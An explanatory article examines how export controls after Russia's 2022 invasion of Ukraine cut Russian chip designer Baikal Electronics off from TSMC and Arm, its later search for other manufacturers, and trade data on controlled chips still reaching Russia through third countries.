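# Baikal Electronics and whether semiconductor export controls work

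## What was Baikal Electronics, and how was its chip supply cut off?

Baikal Electronics is a Russian company that designs computer processors. Its main customers are Russian state bodies and state-owned firms. Until 2022, a factory in Taiwan made its chips. That year the United States, Taiwan, the European Union and the United Kingdom restricted trade with Russia in response to its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and deliveries stopped. By the company's count, about 150,000 of its processors never reached it.

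Governments use export controls, which legally limit what firms may send abroad and to whom, to keep militarily useful technology from rivals. People dispute whether these controls work. Baikal is a convenient test because the case is small, with one designer, one factory, three products and a series of government measures whose dates are known. But most analysts write about Russia as a whole, and a finding about Baikal may not apply to the whole country.

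### The company and its processors

T-Platforms, a Russian maker of supercomputers, founded Baikal Electronics in January 2012. The state contributed around 5 billion roubles in subsidies. It wanted domestic substitution, the replacement of imported chips, tools or services with domestic ones, but applied the idea loosely. In October 2020 the trade ministry classed Baikal's desktop processor as a domestic product although the silicon came from Taiwan. Varton Group bought more than 70 per cent of the company in 2021. T-Platforms later went bankrupt, and some headlines wrongly named Baikal as the bankrupt company. Baikal grew from 81 employees in 2019 to 205 in 2025, according to www1.ru's *More than 85 thousand new processors were brought to Russia* (2025).

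Baikal is a fabless company, which means it designs chips and pays others to manufacture them. Its chips were made by TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), the world's largest foundry, or manufacturer of chips to customers' designs. Users of computers with Baikal chips included Russian Railways and the Interior Ministry, according to Exovera's *Sanctioned Russian Chipmaker Baikal Electronics May be Resurrecting with Chinese Help*, an analysis drawing on trade data and Russian press reports.

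| Processor | Use | Cores | Process node | Position in early 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baikal-T | Telecoms and industrial equipment | 2, MIPS design from Imagination Technologies | 28 nm | On sale |
| Baikal-M | Desktop computers | 8, Arm Cortex-A57 | 28 nm | Shipping since October 2021 |
| Baikal-S | Servers | 48, Arm Cortex-A75 | 16 nm | Samples only |

A core is the part of a processor that carries out a program's instructions. A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, named in nanometres (nm); a smaller number means denser and usually faster chips. Baikal's products were well behind the most advanced chips. BB.LV's *The Production of Import-Substituted Baikal Processors Fails in Russia* (2025) compares Baikal-M's 28 nm node with the 3 nm node of current laptops and phones, and Exovera says Baikal-S is comparable to server processors that Intel and AMD introduced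 in 2017.

### From core licence to customer

To make the Baikal-M, Baikal needed a licence from Arm, a British company that designs processor cores and sells permission to build chips around them. Arm can license the right to design a chip with its core separately from the right to have that chip manufactured, and this distinction became important for Baikal in May 2022.

Engineers in Moscow then combine the Arm cores with graphics, memory controllers and network connections, and produce a layout that a foundry can print. This requires specialised software, and in 2015 Baikal chose tools from the American firm Synopsys. Each layout follows the design rules of one factory. Urusov (2023) explains in *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* that moving a layout to another factory saves little compared with starting again.

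TSMC prints many copies of the layout on a disc of silicon, which is then cut into individual pieces (Russian reports call them crystals). Before a computer maker can use a piece, it has to be packaged, which means mounting it in a casing with electrical contacts so that it can go on a circuit board. The packaged chip then goes to Russia, where manufacturers build it into computers.

Russia had the design office and the customers, but foreign governments had authority over most of this supply chain. Britain has authority over Arm. The United States has authority over Synopsys and, through a legal mechanism described below, over foundries that use American machines. Taiwan controls its own exports, and any country along the route can stop goods in transit. For example, customs officers confiscated Baikal-T1 chips on their way from Latvia into Belarus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's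 Baikal has produced 85,000 of its CPUs since 2012*.

The company had faced this problem before, in March 2013, when US export restrictions on T-Platforms suspended a planned licence agreement between Baikal and Arm. Baikal built its first processor around MIPS cores from Imagination Technologies, another British firm. The United States lifted the restrictions at the end of 2013, and Arm signed the agreement in February 2014. Over the next eight years Baikal became more dependent on Arm, whose cores it used in both Baikal-M and Baikal-S.

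### The American rule and TSMC's halt

American export law ordinarily covers goods that leave the United States, or foreign goods with enough American content. A foreign direct product rule extends it to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued such a rule for Russia in *Implementation of Sanctions Against Russia Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2022), which took effect on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine.

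A foreign-made chip falls under the rule if it meets two conditions. First, it must be the direct product of listed US software or technology, or come from a plant in which a major component is such a product. Second, there must be knowledge that the chip is going to Russia, or into parts or equipment made in Russia or bound for it. Such a chip requires a US licence, and officials have a general policy of denying applications.

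The requirement applies to shipments to any destination. The bureau chose that wording to cover multi-step manufacturing, so a foundry could not lawfully send bare silicon to a third country for packaging if it knew the finished chips would end up in Russia. The bureau exempted 32 countries that had committed to similar controls: the 27 EU members, Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Taiwan was not in that first group, so the American rule applied directly to TSMC.

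A week later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Further Imposition of Sanctions Against Russia With the Addition of Certain Entities* (2022) added Baikal Electronics and 90 others to the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. For Baikal, the licence requirement covers every item under US export jurisdiction, with no exceptions, and the policy is to deny applications. The entry took effect on 3 March 2022, though some databases give the publication date, 9 March. Officials justified all 91 listings by citing support for Russia's security services, military and defence sectors or military research, and gave no details specific to Baikal.

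Within days of the invasion, TSMC had already begun telling Russian customers, including Baikal, that it would no longer make their chips, Data Center Dynamics reported. The order of events suggests that American restrictions were more likely the reason than the Taiwanese sanctions the outlet cited. Taiwan's government had announced within a day of the invasion that it would join the sanctions, and its economics minister had promised a review of all exports to Russia, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Sanctions in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. But Taiwan published no list of barred goods until April, so the detailed prohibition in force when TSMC stopped was the American one.

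The last recorded shipment from TSMC to Baikal is dated 25 March 2022, three weeks after the Entity List entry, according to Exovera. The March rule let goods already aboard a carrier on 3 March continue to their destination, which may explain the gap, or the trade record may show when the shipment arrived rather than when it left. Baikal's last reported delivery from abroad came through China in August 2022. It seems to have consisted of aluminium parts for Baikal-S, a processor that never went into mass production.

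### Taiwan's list and the European measures

Taiwan's Bureau of Foreign Trade issued its first list of restricted exports to Russia on 6 April 2022. The list covered 57 categories of goods that exporters could no longer send there without a permit, according to *Taiwan Issues List of Russia-related Export Controls*, published that month by the lawyers Tsai and Chen (2022). Taiwan Today's *Taiwan expands economic sanctions against Russia over Ukraine invasion* (2022) confirms that the list took effect immediately and included integrated circuit parts and memory chips. Taiwan extended the ban to Belarus in May. Many accounts, including Urusov's, date the restrictions to June 2022, which seems to come from press coverage of the combined list for both countries. DIGITIMES reported that list on 30 May in Chuang and Hwang's *Taiwan restricts exports of strategic high-tech commodities to Russia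 and Belarus*.

That coverage made the technical limits widely known, but accounts of them also differ. According to Urusov, a 32-bit arithmetic unit (the circuit that does the calculating) was enough by itself for refusal. The FPS Review's *Taiwan Export Ban Restricts Russia and Belarus* gives a fuller wording, which combines the 32-bit condition with a speed of 5 gigaflops, or 5 billion calculations a second. Taiwan also barred processors with a clock frequency above 25 MHz, those with certain fast links between chips, and circuits with more than 144 pins or a gate delay under 0.4 nanoseconds.

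The discrepancy makes no difference for Baikal, because even its slowest processor, the Baikal-T1, runs at up to 1.2 GHz, 48 times the frequency limit. Limits this low effectively ban all modern processors.

An exporter that broke the Taiwanese rules risked a fine of up to NT$3 million (about US$102,000) or suspension of its trading licence for up to a year, according to AmCham Taiwan. TSMC could easily absorb the fine, but a suspension or a dispute with Washington over American equipment would do it serious harm.

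Other governments also sanctioned Baikal. BlackSeaNews' *Baikal Electronics*, an entry in a Ukrainian sanctions database, dates the EU listing to 15 March 2022, the Canadian one to 8 April and the British one to 4 May. The EU date matches an amendment in the consolidated regulation from the European Union (2022). On 15 September, the United States added blocking sanctions, which freeze assets and forbid Americans to deal with the company. Most of these listings changed little in practice because the foundry was already closed to Baikal, but the British one was different because of Arm.

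### What the British asset freeze did to the Arm licence

The UK listing appears in the *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2022) from the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation. Ministers used an urgent procedure that let them rely on similar measures by an ally, the EU, and the notice gives no separate evidence about Baikal. Anyone under British jurisdiction had to freeze the company's funds and economic resources, and could not make funds or resources available to it, directly or indirectly, without a government licence. Breaching these rules is a criminal offence.

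The notice does not mention Arm or processor designs, but under the general duty, Arm could no longer provide services to Baikal or take its money. Licences that Arm had already granted stayed valid, as both Urusov and Data Center Dynamics reported, so Baikal could keep using the technology they covered.

dfnc.ru's *New Challenges for Russian CPUs*, a summary of reporting by the Russian newspaper Kommersant, shows where the line fell. Baikal held rights both to design and to produce its processors up to and including Baikal-S. For the next generation, Baikal-M2 for desktops, Baikal-L for laptops and Baikal-S2 for servers, it held design rights only. Its engineers could finish those chips on paper, but Baikal had no right to have them made, and any foundry that took the order would risk infringing Arm's patents. The alternative was to rebuild the processors around an open architecture, one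 that needs no permission from Arm. The same summary put the price of that at one to two years and up to a billion roubles per processor.

The British measure therefore affected the company's future products, while the American and Taiwanese measures affected its existing ones. Baikal still had the rights to produce Baikal-M and Baikal-S, but it had lost access to the foundry it needed to make them.

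### The processors held in Taiwan

Baikal's chief executive, Andrei Evdokimov, gave the fullest figures in October 2025. According to www1.ru's *Taiwan's TSMC "Threw" Russian Processor Developer Baikal in 2022*, the company had ordered more than 200,000 processors and received about 60,000 Baikal-M and Baikal-T chips before the spring of 2022. More than 150,000 finished or part-finished processors remained in Taiwan, and Evdokimov said Baikal was not getting its money back either.

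On those numbers TSMC delivered at most 30 per cent of the order, or about 29 per cent if the total is taken as the sum of the two quantities. Earlier in 2025 Evdokimov had said that 85,000 processors had been imported since production began, 150,000 Baikal-M had been seized in Taiwan, and an order for 15,000 Baikal-S had been cancelled. The 85,000 covers the company's whole history, which may explain the difference, and would put the share delivered at about 36 per cent of the chips made. The share for Baikal-M alone must be lower than either figure, because the deliveries include Baikal-T chips and the seized stock does not. All these numbers come from the company, which has reason to stress its losses, but its count of the missing chips has held steady. In May 2026 its representative Leonid Salnikov still put them at about 150,000, according to www1.ru's *In 7-8 years* (2026).

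Delivery delays made the loss larger. Baikal had ordered 130,000 processors in November 2020 and expected the first of them in the third quarter of 2021, but the pandemic and the worldwide chip shortage pushed deliveries back. If TSMC had kept to the schedule, more of the processors would have been in Russia when the controls took effect.

There were almost no Baikal-S chips to seize because the company had obtained only pre-production samples when the war began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Despite restrictions, Russia allegedly finds new way to produce sanctioned 48-core Baikal-S*. According to Exovera, Baikal Electronics had planned to import 10,000 of the chips in 2022 and 30,000 in 2023, and hoped to reach 600,000 a year by 2025.

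### Why the controls were easy to enforce

Export controls often fail because the seller cannot tell who will end up with the goods. TSMC knew who its customer was because it made the Baikal-M to Baikal's design and on Baikal's order, and Baikal was on the Entity List from 3 March 2022. Officials therefore needed one foundry to stop production and, for later products, one licensor to stop licensing, and did not have to monitor a market of distributors.

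Compliance also cost little outside Russia. The country accounted for a fraction of one per cent of world chip sales, according to industry figures that Data Center Dynamics cited. TSMC's *2022 Annual Report* discusses the measures against Russia alongside American controls on China and Huawei, and reports no material effect on the company's results from any of them. Taiwan had so little direct trade with Russia that the Taipei Times (2023) called its part in the sanctions largely symbolic. It was less symbolic for Baikal, whose processors all came from Taiwan.

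The foundry that made Baikal's chips did not depend on Russian orders, and its government had no large industry selling to Russia. Either condition would have been a reason to look for exemptions or delay. Baikal's case therefore provides little evidence of how well export controls hold when compliance is expensive.

### Three meanings of "work"

People who argue over whether chip controls work often mean different results. The narrowest is **stopping the named goods**, so that the listed buyer does not get the listed processors. A control can also work by **raising cost and delay**, so that the buyer still gets a chip, but it arrives later, costs more or is worse. The most demanding is **reducing what the target country can do** with its armed forces, industry or computing as a whole.

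The United States sought the last of these with its rule of February 2022, which was meant to deny Russia what it "needs to project power" and to impair its key industrial sectors. The 150,000 processors in Taiwan are strong evidence only that the controls stopped one company's orders at its main supplier. The estimate that replacing Arm's cores would take one to two years and a billion roubles concerns cost and delay, and how much Baikal actually paid depends on its later search for another manufacturer.

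Evidence about the country's abilities is harder to interpret. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, told a parliamentary committee that firms had built 23,000 computers, servers and storage systems on Russian-designed chips in 2022 and would have built many more if the processors had arrived (Meduza, *Foreign manufacturers stop delivering ‘Russian’ Baikal and Elbrus microchips to Russia*, 2022). The figure includes machines with chips from MCST, Russia's other main processor designer, but not machines with foreign processors, and a ministry that cannot buy a Baikal computer may buy one with an Intel processor instead. Exovera reports that the head of Promobit, a Russian server maker, said in June 2022 that Russian firms would have to rely on foreign designs without Baikal-S. A year later Urusov found that processors for ordinary computers were still widely available in Russia,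 while server equipment was much harder to get. The loss to Russian computing therefore depended less on Baikal's missing chips than on how many foreign chips still came in through third countries.

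## Could Baikal find another way to make its processors?

Without TSMC, Baikal had finished designs but no factory to make them. It could look for a factory in Russia, import unpackaged chips and package them there, or take the designs to a foundry in another country. By late 2026, Baikal had a manufacturer for simple control chips, but it does not name the company. There is no public evidence that its main processors have returned to volume production.

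### Russian factories

Russia's most advanced plant, Mikron's, works at 90 nm, according to www1.ru's *Baikal to Supply 1.5 Million Baikal-U Chips Under 1 Billion Ruble Contract* (2026). That is too coarse for Baikal-M, which needs 28 nm, and Baikal-S, which needs 16 nm. Baikal Electronics' conference slides, *Итоговая конференция 2021* (2021), list the next-generation laptop chip, Baikal-L, at 12 nm and the next-generation server chip, Baikal-S2, at 6 nm.

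Process node names are no longer exact measurements, but if they were, a circuit made at 90 nm would cover about ten times the area it covers at 28 nm, and more than thirty times the area at 16 nm. A 48-core server processor would be too large to print in one piece at 90 nm.

Baikal's chief executive, Andrei Evdokimov, said in October 2025 that Russian plants could not make any Baikal processor and that production would always need foreign partners, according to www1.ru's *Producing Baikal processors in Russia turned out to be impossible* (2025). He said Russia was developing production at 90 and 60 nm and had begun work towards 28 nm.

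Official targets are more optimistic. In 2022 the government announced $38.3 billion for the microelectronics industry and set a goal of making 28 nm chips by 2030, according to Morphy in *Russia's primary chipmaker is struggling with a defect rate of about 50*. TSMC reached that node in 2011. In May 2026 Baikal's representative Leonid Salnikov said Baikal-M production could start in Russia in seven or eight years (2033 or 2034), but only if Russian engineers first build a lithography machine, the device that prints circuit patterns on silicon.

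### Packaging in Russia

Packaging needs less advanced machinery than printing silicon, so it was a more realistic first step. Baikal gave the work to GS Nanotech, a firm in the Kaliningrad region. In March 2024 the newspaper Vedomosti reported that more than half of the processors were defective. Meduza's *Half the processors made by Russian computer chipmaker Baikal Electronics are reportedly* (2024) attributes the claim to several unnamed sources. Tom's Hardware's *Half of Russian-made chips are defective* quotes one of them referring to defective batches rather than defective chips, so the figure is rough. The sources blamed badly configured equipment and a lack of trained technicians. The defects arose when workers mounted the silicon, although some headlines implied that the processors themselves were faulty.

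Anatoly Korsakov, who heads the Russian processor firm Tramplin Electronics, described the difficulty of packaging processors in ComNews' *Такого в стране ещё не делали — значит, сделаем первыми* (2026). Workers cut up the silicon disc, set each piece on a base, seal the gaps with a very fluid compound and fit a lid that spreads the heat. His company's processor connects to its base through more than ten thousand tiny contacts, and Russian suppliers do not make some of the materials. Korsakov said that no earlier Russian attempt at packaging had reached series production. He was promoting his own packaging project, which gives him a reason to stress how new it is.

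Baikal responded to the defects by adding two packaging partners, Milandr and Mikron, but then ran out of silicon. Salnikov said GS Nanotech's work ended in 2025 because there were no more pieces to package, according to www1.ru. A Russian packaging line could have used the stock in Taiwan. Baikal's slides show that 150,000 good pieces of Baikal-M silicon existed at the end of 2021, the same number the company later counted as lost.

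### Moving the designs to another foundry

Engineers assemble a chip's layout from a library of small ready-made circuits, which the foundry supplies to suit its machines. Another foundry has a different library, different rules about how close wires may run, and transistors that switch at different speeds. Baikal could keep the logic of Baikal-M if it changed foundries, but it would have to place and connect the circuits again, recheck the timing of every signal, and pay for new masks, the stencils through which a foundry prints the pattern. Tom's Hardware estimated that Baikal would need about a year to start mass production of Baikal-S at a new foundry.

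Evdokimov said that Russia had no more than about ten senior physical design engineers, the specialists who turn a circuit into a layout, and that some important posts had stayed empty for years.

The new foundry would also face a legal risk, because the American rule of February 2022 covers Chinese plants that rely on US equipment. According to the Carnegie Endowment, US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo threatened in March 2022 to in effect shut down SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation), China's leading foundry, if it supplied Russia. SMIC depends on foreign machines, so the threat was credible, and Baikal's orders were too small to justify the risk. Maria Shagina and Emily Kilcrease, who study sanctions, forecast in 2022 that China would help Russia only cautiously.

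Evdokimov has been more optimistic in public. He said in October 2025 that there were many options abroad for chips at 28 nm or older nodes. That would cover Baikal-M and Baikal-T, but not the 16 nm Baikal-S. His company had begun taking orders for Baikal-M and Baikal-L that summer. In August 2025, www1.ru reported that it planned to deliver tens of thousands of chips by the end of the year and more than 100,000 in 2026. At that point Baikal had sold every existing Baikal-M, and Baikal-L was still in development.

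Baikal has not shown that it met either target. The shortage of silicon that ended the packaging work in 2025 suggests that Baikal missed the first. It also lacks Arm's permission to produce Baikal-L.

### Who made the 1,000 Baikal-S chips?

A small delivery of server processors is the best evidence that Baikal found a new foundry for one of its main products. In November 2024 Vasily Shpak, the deputy industry minister, said that 1,000 Baikal-S chips had reached Russia, but their origin was not disclosed. The plan was to share them among server makers, who would design machines around them. According to www1.ru, most went to a large company in which the state holds a stake, and that company distributed them for government orders.

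Baikal's slides show that it planned to make 10,000 Baikal-S chips in 2022 and 30,000 in 2023. The batch was 2.5 per cent of that total, and it arrived a year after the end of 2023. Tom's Hardware seems to have been mistaken in reporting a target of 600,000 Baikal-S chips a year by 2025, because the slides give that forecast for the Baikal-M, a desktop processor.

Exovera concluded in 2025 that a Chinese foundry had probably made the chips, and that SMIC was the most likely candidate. It argues mainly by ruling out other countries. Exovera lists eight places with plants that can produce chips at 16 nm or below: Taiwan, Japan, the United States, the Netherlands, Ireland, Israel, South Korea and China. Apart from China, these are the United States and its close allies or partners, whose plants are unlikely to work for a sanctioned Russian firm, secretly or unwittingly. SMIC has had a 14 nm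 line since 2019 but removed that service from its website in March 2023. Exovera suggests that SMIC would want to hide any link with Baikal to avoid tighter limits on the Dutch lithography machines it uses.

Exovera also points to a declaration of conformity that Baikal obtained for the chip in January 2025, and to a job advertisement from that May for a project manager who had organised chip production abroad and knew about export controls. Neither is much evidence of who makes the chip. Baikal would want such a manager whether it had found a foundry or was still looking for one. The declaration gives Russia as the place of origin, which Exovera calls probably a deliberate misrepresentation. But Baikal's 2021 slides described both Baikal-M and Baikal-S as products made in Russia under a government decree, even though TSMC was manufacturing them at the time, so the label may simply follow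 Russian procurement rules.

The main rival explanation is that the chips were leftover TSMC stock that someone smuggled out. Exovera considers this less likely because more than two years had passed and Taiwan appeared to enforce its controls strictly. But Baikal's production schedule makes the leftover-stock explanation more plausible than Exovera allows. The company expected 600 Baikal-S chips in March 2022, and chips take months to make, so TSMC had probably started on them before the invasion. A stock of roughly the right size could therefore have existed. Tom's Hardware raises another possibility, that Baikal ordered new chips from TSMC through a front company, but TSMC would then have had to overlook a design it had handled before.

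A second delivery would suggest that the chips came from a new foundry rather than leftover stock. Baikal said in 2025 that it would receive another batch by the end of that year, but no one has announced that it arrived. Baikal-S chips appeared in November 2026 in the storage servers of a new supercomputer at Moscow State University, according to CNews' *«Группа Астра», «Байкал Электроникс» и «Спинтроника» при поддержке Минобрнауки создали полностью российскую* (2026), but those could have come from the original 1,000. The lack of a confirmed second batch weakens Exovera's case, although a Chinese foundry could have made one trial lot and then stopped. It is still not publicly known who made the chips.

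### What Baikal sells in 2026

Baikal-T, the company's oldest processor, accounts for most of the 85,000 chips it had delivered by the end of 2024 (Ali, 2025, *Baikal Electronics hits 85,000-processor milestone as new microcontroller goes into production*). In November 2026 a firm in the group of the state telecoms company Rostelecom sought equipment to filter and block internet traffic, and specified Baikal-T alongside Intel chips. But CNews' *Создатели решений для блокировок в Рунете ищут в пару к Intel российские* (2026) reports that production of Baikal-T had ended in 2022 because of the sanctions and that the remaining stock had sold out.

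The company has turned to microcontrollers, small processors that control a single device such as a heat meter or an electric motor. Serial production of its Baikal-U began in April 2025. The chip has three cores, runs at up to 200 MHz and costs about 950 roubles, according to www1.ru (2026). It replaces products from European and American suppliers that have left Russia, so the sanctions that cut Baikal off from TSMC also removed some of its competitors.

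In spring 2026 Baikal signed its largest commercial contract, to supply the automation firm Reglab with at least 1.5 million of these chips within a year for more than a billion roubles. ComNews' *От микроконтроллеров до искусственного интеллекта* (2026), a company announcement from September, offers the chips in unlimited quantities but also shows that Reglab's products were still in trials before series production.

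Baikal-U does not need a licence from Arm because it uses RISC-V, an open architecture, with cores from the Russian designer CloudBEAR. According to Design & Reuse's *Baikal Electronics allies with IP-cores domestic developer* (2022), Baikal's main shareholder, Varton Group, had bought a stake in CloudBEAR by January 2022, so Baikal had begun to prepare an alternative to Arm before the invasion of Ukraine.

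Baikal still needs a foreign foundry. It will not say who makes the microcontroller, but www1.ru infers that the plant is probably in Asia. A Taiwanese plant could not lawfully supply the chip without a permit, because it runs at eight times Taiwan's frequency limit. The American rule would also apply to any Asian foundry that uses US equipment, unless the foundry is in an exempt country. Baikal therefore seems to have found a manufacturer that either avoids American technology or accepts the risk of penalties, but the microcontroller is much simpler than the processors Baikal lost.

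Baikal is also designing an AI processor. In autumn 2026 it demonstrated the design on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture to test a design before sending it to a foundry. *Baikal builds Russia's Nvidia alternative* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the prototype ran image-recognition tasks. The planned first product, Baikal-AI-E1, would be comparable to Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and cameras, rather than to the large accelerators in data centres. The prototype shows that the design works, but Baikal would still need a foundry to produce the processor.

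Peddie describes Baikal as moving from selling processors towards developing designs and architectures, and lists changes of ownership among the pressures on Russia's AI hardware effort. The best-documented ownership change at Baikal, Varton's purchase of a majority stake in 2021, came before the controls, so they could not have caused it.

### Elbrus returns and Irtysh arrives

Like Baikal, MCST, which designs the Elbrus processors, used TSMC and lost access in 2022. In June 2026 four unnamed industry sources said that MCST had resumed production in a "friendly country" and was bringing chips into Russia again, according to CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* (2026). Two of the sources worked for electronics manufacturers and two were senior managers at chip companies. The volumes were thousands of the server processor Elbrus-16S and dozens of the smaller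 Elbrus-2S3, both made on a 16 nm process, according to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service* (2026). MCST has not commented.

CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026) reports that in July the technology company Sitronics announced prototype servers with the Elbrus-16S. This fits the sources' account, though a few prototypes would not require much new production.

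If the account is right, a foundry outside the sanctioning countries was willing to make 16 nm chips for a Russian customer by 2026. That makes Exovera's theory about Baikal-S more believable, since China is the only place on Exovera's list that is not a close American ally or partner. It also means that the lack of a foundry may not fully explain Baikal's position. MCST owns its architecture and needs no licence from Arm, but this cannot explain the difference between the two companies in the case of Baikal-S, which Baikal already had the right to produce.

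MCST also had a customer, the state, that could not easily wait for chips. MCST's lack of new chips disrupted state defence orders, and in 2024 the trade ministry put the company under external management. State pressure may have helped MCST find a manufacturer, although no public account of the arrangement exists.

Tramplin Electronics made its Irtysh processors more quickly by using a design from the Chinese company Loongson. It did not have to develop its own processor or move one between foundries. Korsakov said in September 2026 that Tramplin had gone from prototypes to finished processors in a year, and the company was shipping its first production batches. Promobit, whose head had predicted in 2022 that Russian companies would have to rely on foreign designs, is among the firms building servers around Irtysh.

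### Prevention, delay and commercial weakness

The reported dates suggest a delay of about four years for MCST. That description does not fit Baikal so far. More than four and a half years after TSMC stopped, Baikal-T is out of production, Baikal-M has no confirmed new manufacturer, and the only known delivery of Baikal-S beyond samples is 1,000 chips. Baikal returned to serial manufacture after three years, but with a different and much simpler chip. Delay also leaves a processor further behind newer models. A server processor comparable to models from 2017 would have been five years behind in 2022 and is nine years behind in 2026.

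The controls explain only part of the gap between Baikal's plans and its sales. The slides forecast deliveries of 300,000 Baikal-M chips in 2022, rising to 600,000 in 2025, but the company had received only 8,000 by the end of 2021 and had little record of selling in volume. Stanislav Poplavsky, of the Russian computer maker Fplus, said in 2026 that about 97 per cent of equipment in government agencies ran on Intel processors and another 2 per cent on AMD's. He added that officials had been unable to encourage purchases of Russian electronics because supply was so uncertain. The halt therefore probably reduced demand as well as supply, and it is hard to tell how many chips Baikal would have sold without it.

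Money was another obstacle. The slides show budgets of 4.3 billion roubles for Baikal-L and 6.3 billion for Baikal-S2, about ten times the value of the company's largest commercial contract in 2026. As a direct result of the controls, Baikal had also lost the money it paid for the chips in Taiwan.

Baikal-T suggests that commercial reasons mattered too. If many foreign foundries will take 28 nm work, as Evdokimov says, Baikal could in principle have moved this chip to one of them. It has not done so in four years, although at least one customer still wants the chip. The most likely reason is that sales of an ageing two-core processor would not cover the cost of a new layout and new masks.

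## How many controlled chips still reached Russia?

Russia kept importing controlled chips in large quantities after 2022, mostly through China and Hong Kong. It paid more for them than before the invasion, and its total imports of sanctioned goods fell. Traders could do little for Baikal, however, because its missing processors were in Taiwan and no one else sold them.

### Why a finished chip is harder to stop

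TSMC knew that the Baikal-M was for Baikal, but an Intel desktop processor is one of millions of identical chips. Intel sells to distributors and computer makers, distributors sell to smaller resellers, and a chip may change hands several times before a trader in a country without controls sells it to a Russian importer. Shipping goods to a barred destination through a third country is called re-export. Intel may know only the first buyer, and customs officers in the exporting country see a lawful shipment to somewhere like Hong Kong. Chips are also small and valuable, so even a modest parcel can matter.

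Russia buys from many sellers, so blacklisting one of them removes little of the supply. *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), traces Russia's imports of "battlefield goods", 45 categories of mostly electronic products that Ukraine's allies most want to keep out of Russian weapons. Russia imported $8.77 billion of these goods between January and October 2023, and the largest seller accounted for $159 million, or less than 2 per cent. The KSE researchers argue that control has to begin with the manufacturer's first sale to a distributor, because goods become harder to trace with each later sale.

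Many of these products never pass through the country whose company designed them. About 27 per cent of the battlefield goods were made in factories outside the sanctioning countries for companies based inside them, and roughly two-thirds of those goods came from China. The American rule of 2022 can cover such goods, but some other governments' controls do not extend abroad in the same way.

Trade statistics are not much help in finding controlled goods diverted to Russia. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, an April 2026 KSE report by Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, points out that the sanctioning countries sell far more of these goods to China than they ever sold to Russia. A quantity that would matter a great deal to Russian factories is too small to stand out in the ordinary trade with China, Hong Kong, Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

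### What happened to sanctioned imports of every kind

The most detailed measurement is in *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025), which combines Russian customs records up to December 2023 with the accounts of more than two million Russian firms. It also uses a hand-compiled list of which products each of 35 countries had banned, and when. The bans covered 36 per cent of Russia's pre-war imports by value, including cars, machinery, chemicals and luxury goods as well as electronics. None of the study's main results is about chips alone.

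The economists compared how imports of sanctioned and unsanctioned goods changed after the invasion. This comparison removes the effect of wartime shocks that hit both groups alike. The two groups had followed parallel trends before the war, which makes it more likely that the sanctions caused the later gap. Repeating the test with the date of each ban instead of the date of the invasion gave similar results.

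| Imports compared with unsanctioned goods | Change after the invasion |
|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods from the countries that banned them | Down 55% |
| The same kinds of goods from friendly countries, such as China and Turkey | Up nearly 150% |
| The same kinds of goods from all countries together | Down 27% |

A 150 per cent rise in purchases from friendly countries offset only part of the 55 per cent fall in purchases from countries that imposed bans, because it started from a much smaller base. Suppose Russia had bought $100 worth of a product before the war, $86 from countries that later banned it and $14 from friendly ones. A 55 per cent fall reduces the $86 to about $39, and a 150 per cent rise increases the $14 to $35. The total is $74, about a quarter less than before. The split in this example is invented, and the economists estimated each percentage separately, so the real figures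 do not add up exactly. They conclude that trade through friendly countries made up for about half of the loss.

Russian customs officers record both where a shipment came from and where the goods were made, so the economists could tell re-exports of old suppliers' goods from substitutes made by new manufacturers. Almost all of the increase in shipments through friendly countries was re-exports, and around two-thirds of the increase was products made in the sanctioning countries.

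Firms that had imported soon-to-be-sanctioned goods before the war also lost 14 per cent of their revenue compared with similar firms that had not. In science and technology the loss was about 20 per cent. The value of government contracts won by the exposed firms fell by 31 per cent, so the state does not seem to have compensated them with orders. Competitors did not make up the lost output, and the firms' own suppliers and customers lost sales too. However, only 2.5 per cent of Russian firms had imported the goods directly, so the 14 per cent figure does not apply to the economy as a whole.

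### Electronics and chips

KSE's 2024 report covers chips more directly, and its figures suggest the controls were less effective. Before the sanctions, Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month. Imports fell to $565 million a month between March and July 2022 but recovered to $932 million a month in 2023, only 10 per cent below the pre-sanctions average. Semiconductors made up $2.06 billion of these imports in the first ten months of 2023. Imports of a broader set of 485 categories, which the researchers consider critical to the arms industry, remained 28.8 per cent lower than before the sanctions.

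Even the 10 per cent fall may overstate the effect of the controls. Russian buyers stocked up in the last quarter of 2021, when imports of battlefield goods reached $1.59 billion a month, and KSE included those months in its baseline. Without them, the baseline average is about $0.89 billion a month, slightly less than Russia's monthly imports in 2023.

China and Hong Kong shipped about 76 per cent of these goods to Russia, but at least 43.9 per cent of the total were products of companies based in the sanctioning countries, led by Intel at $351 million. Bilousova and colleagues stress that such a sale does not prove that the manufacturer broke any rule.

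More recent figures suggest a much larger fall. In *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, the July edition of the KSE series, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) found that Russia's imports of 50 categories of war-critical goods had fallen by more than half for an extended period. China's share had risen from between 25 and 30 per cent before the war to between 75 and 85 per cent. But the 2024 KSE report used Russian customs data, which have since become incomplete, while the 2026 reports rely on what other countries say they exported to Russia. Those countries have reason to hide sensitive sales, and the United Arab Emirates publishes no detailed figures. Risinger and colleagues accept that their method undercounts re-exports, so the true fall is probably smaller than half.

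Before the war, the Netherlands was Russia's main supplier of integrated circuits, the category that governments guard most closely. It shipped about $20 million worth a month in 2021, and $63 million in December alone. Hong Kong then became the main supplier, but by the countries' own reports its shipments barely matched the earlier Dutch ones. The KSE researchers think many of these chips are Western products that traders resell at a mark-up, because China has replaced Western suppliers of simpler electronic parts but not of processors.

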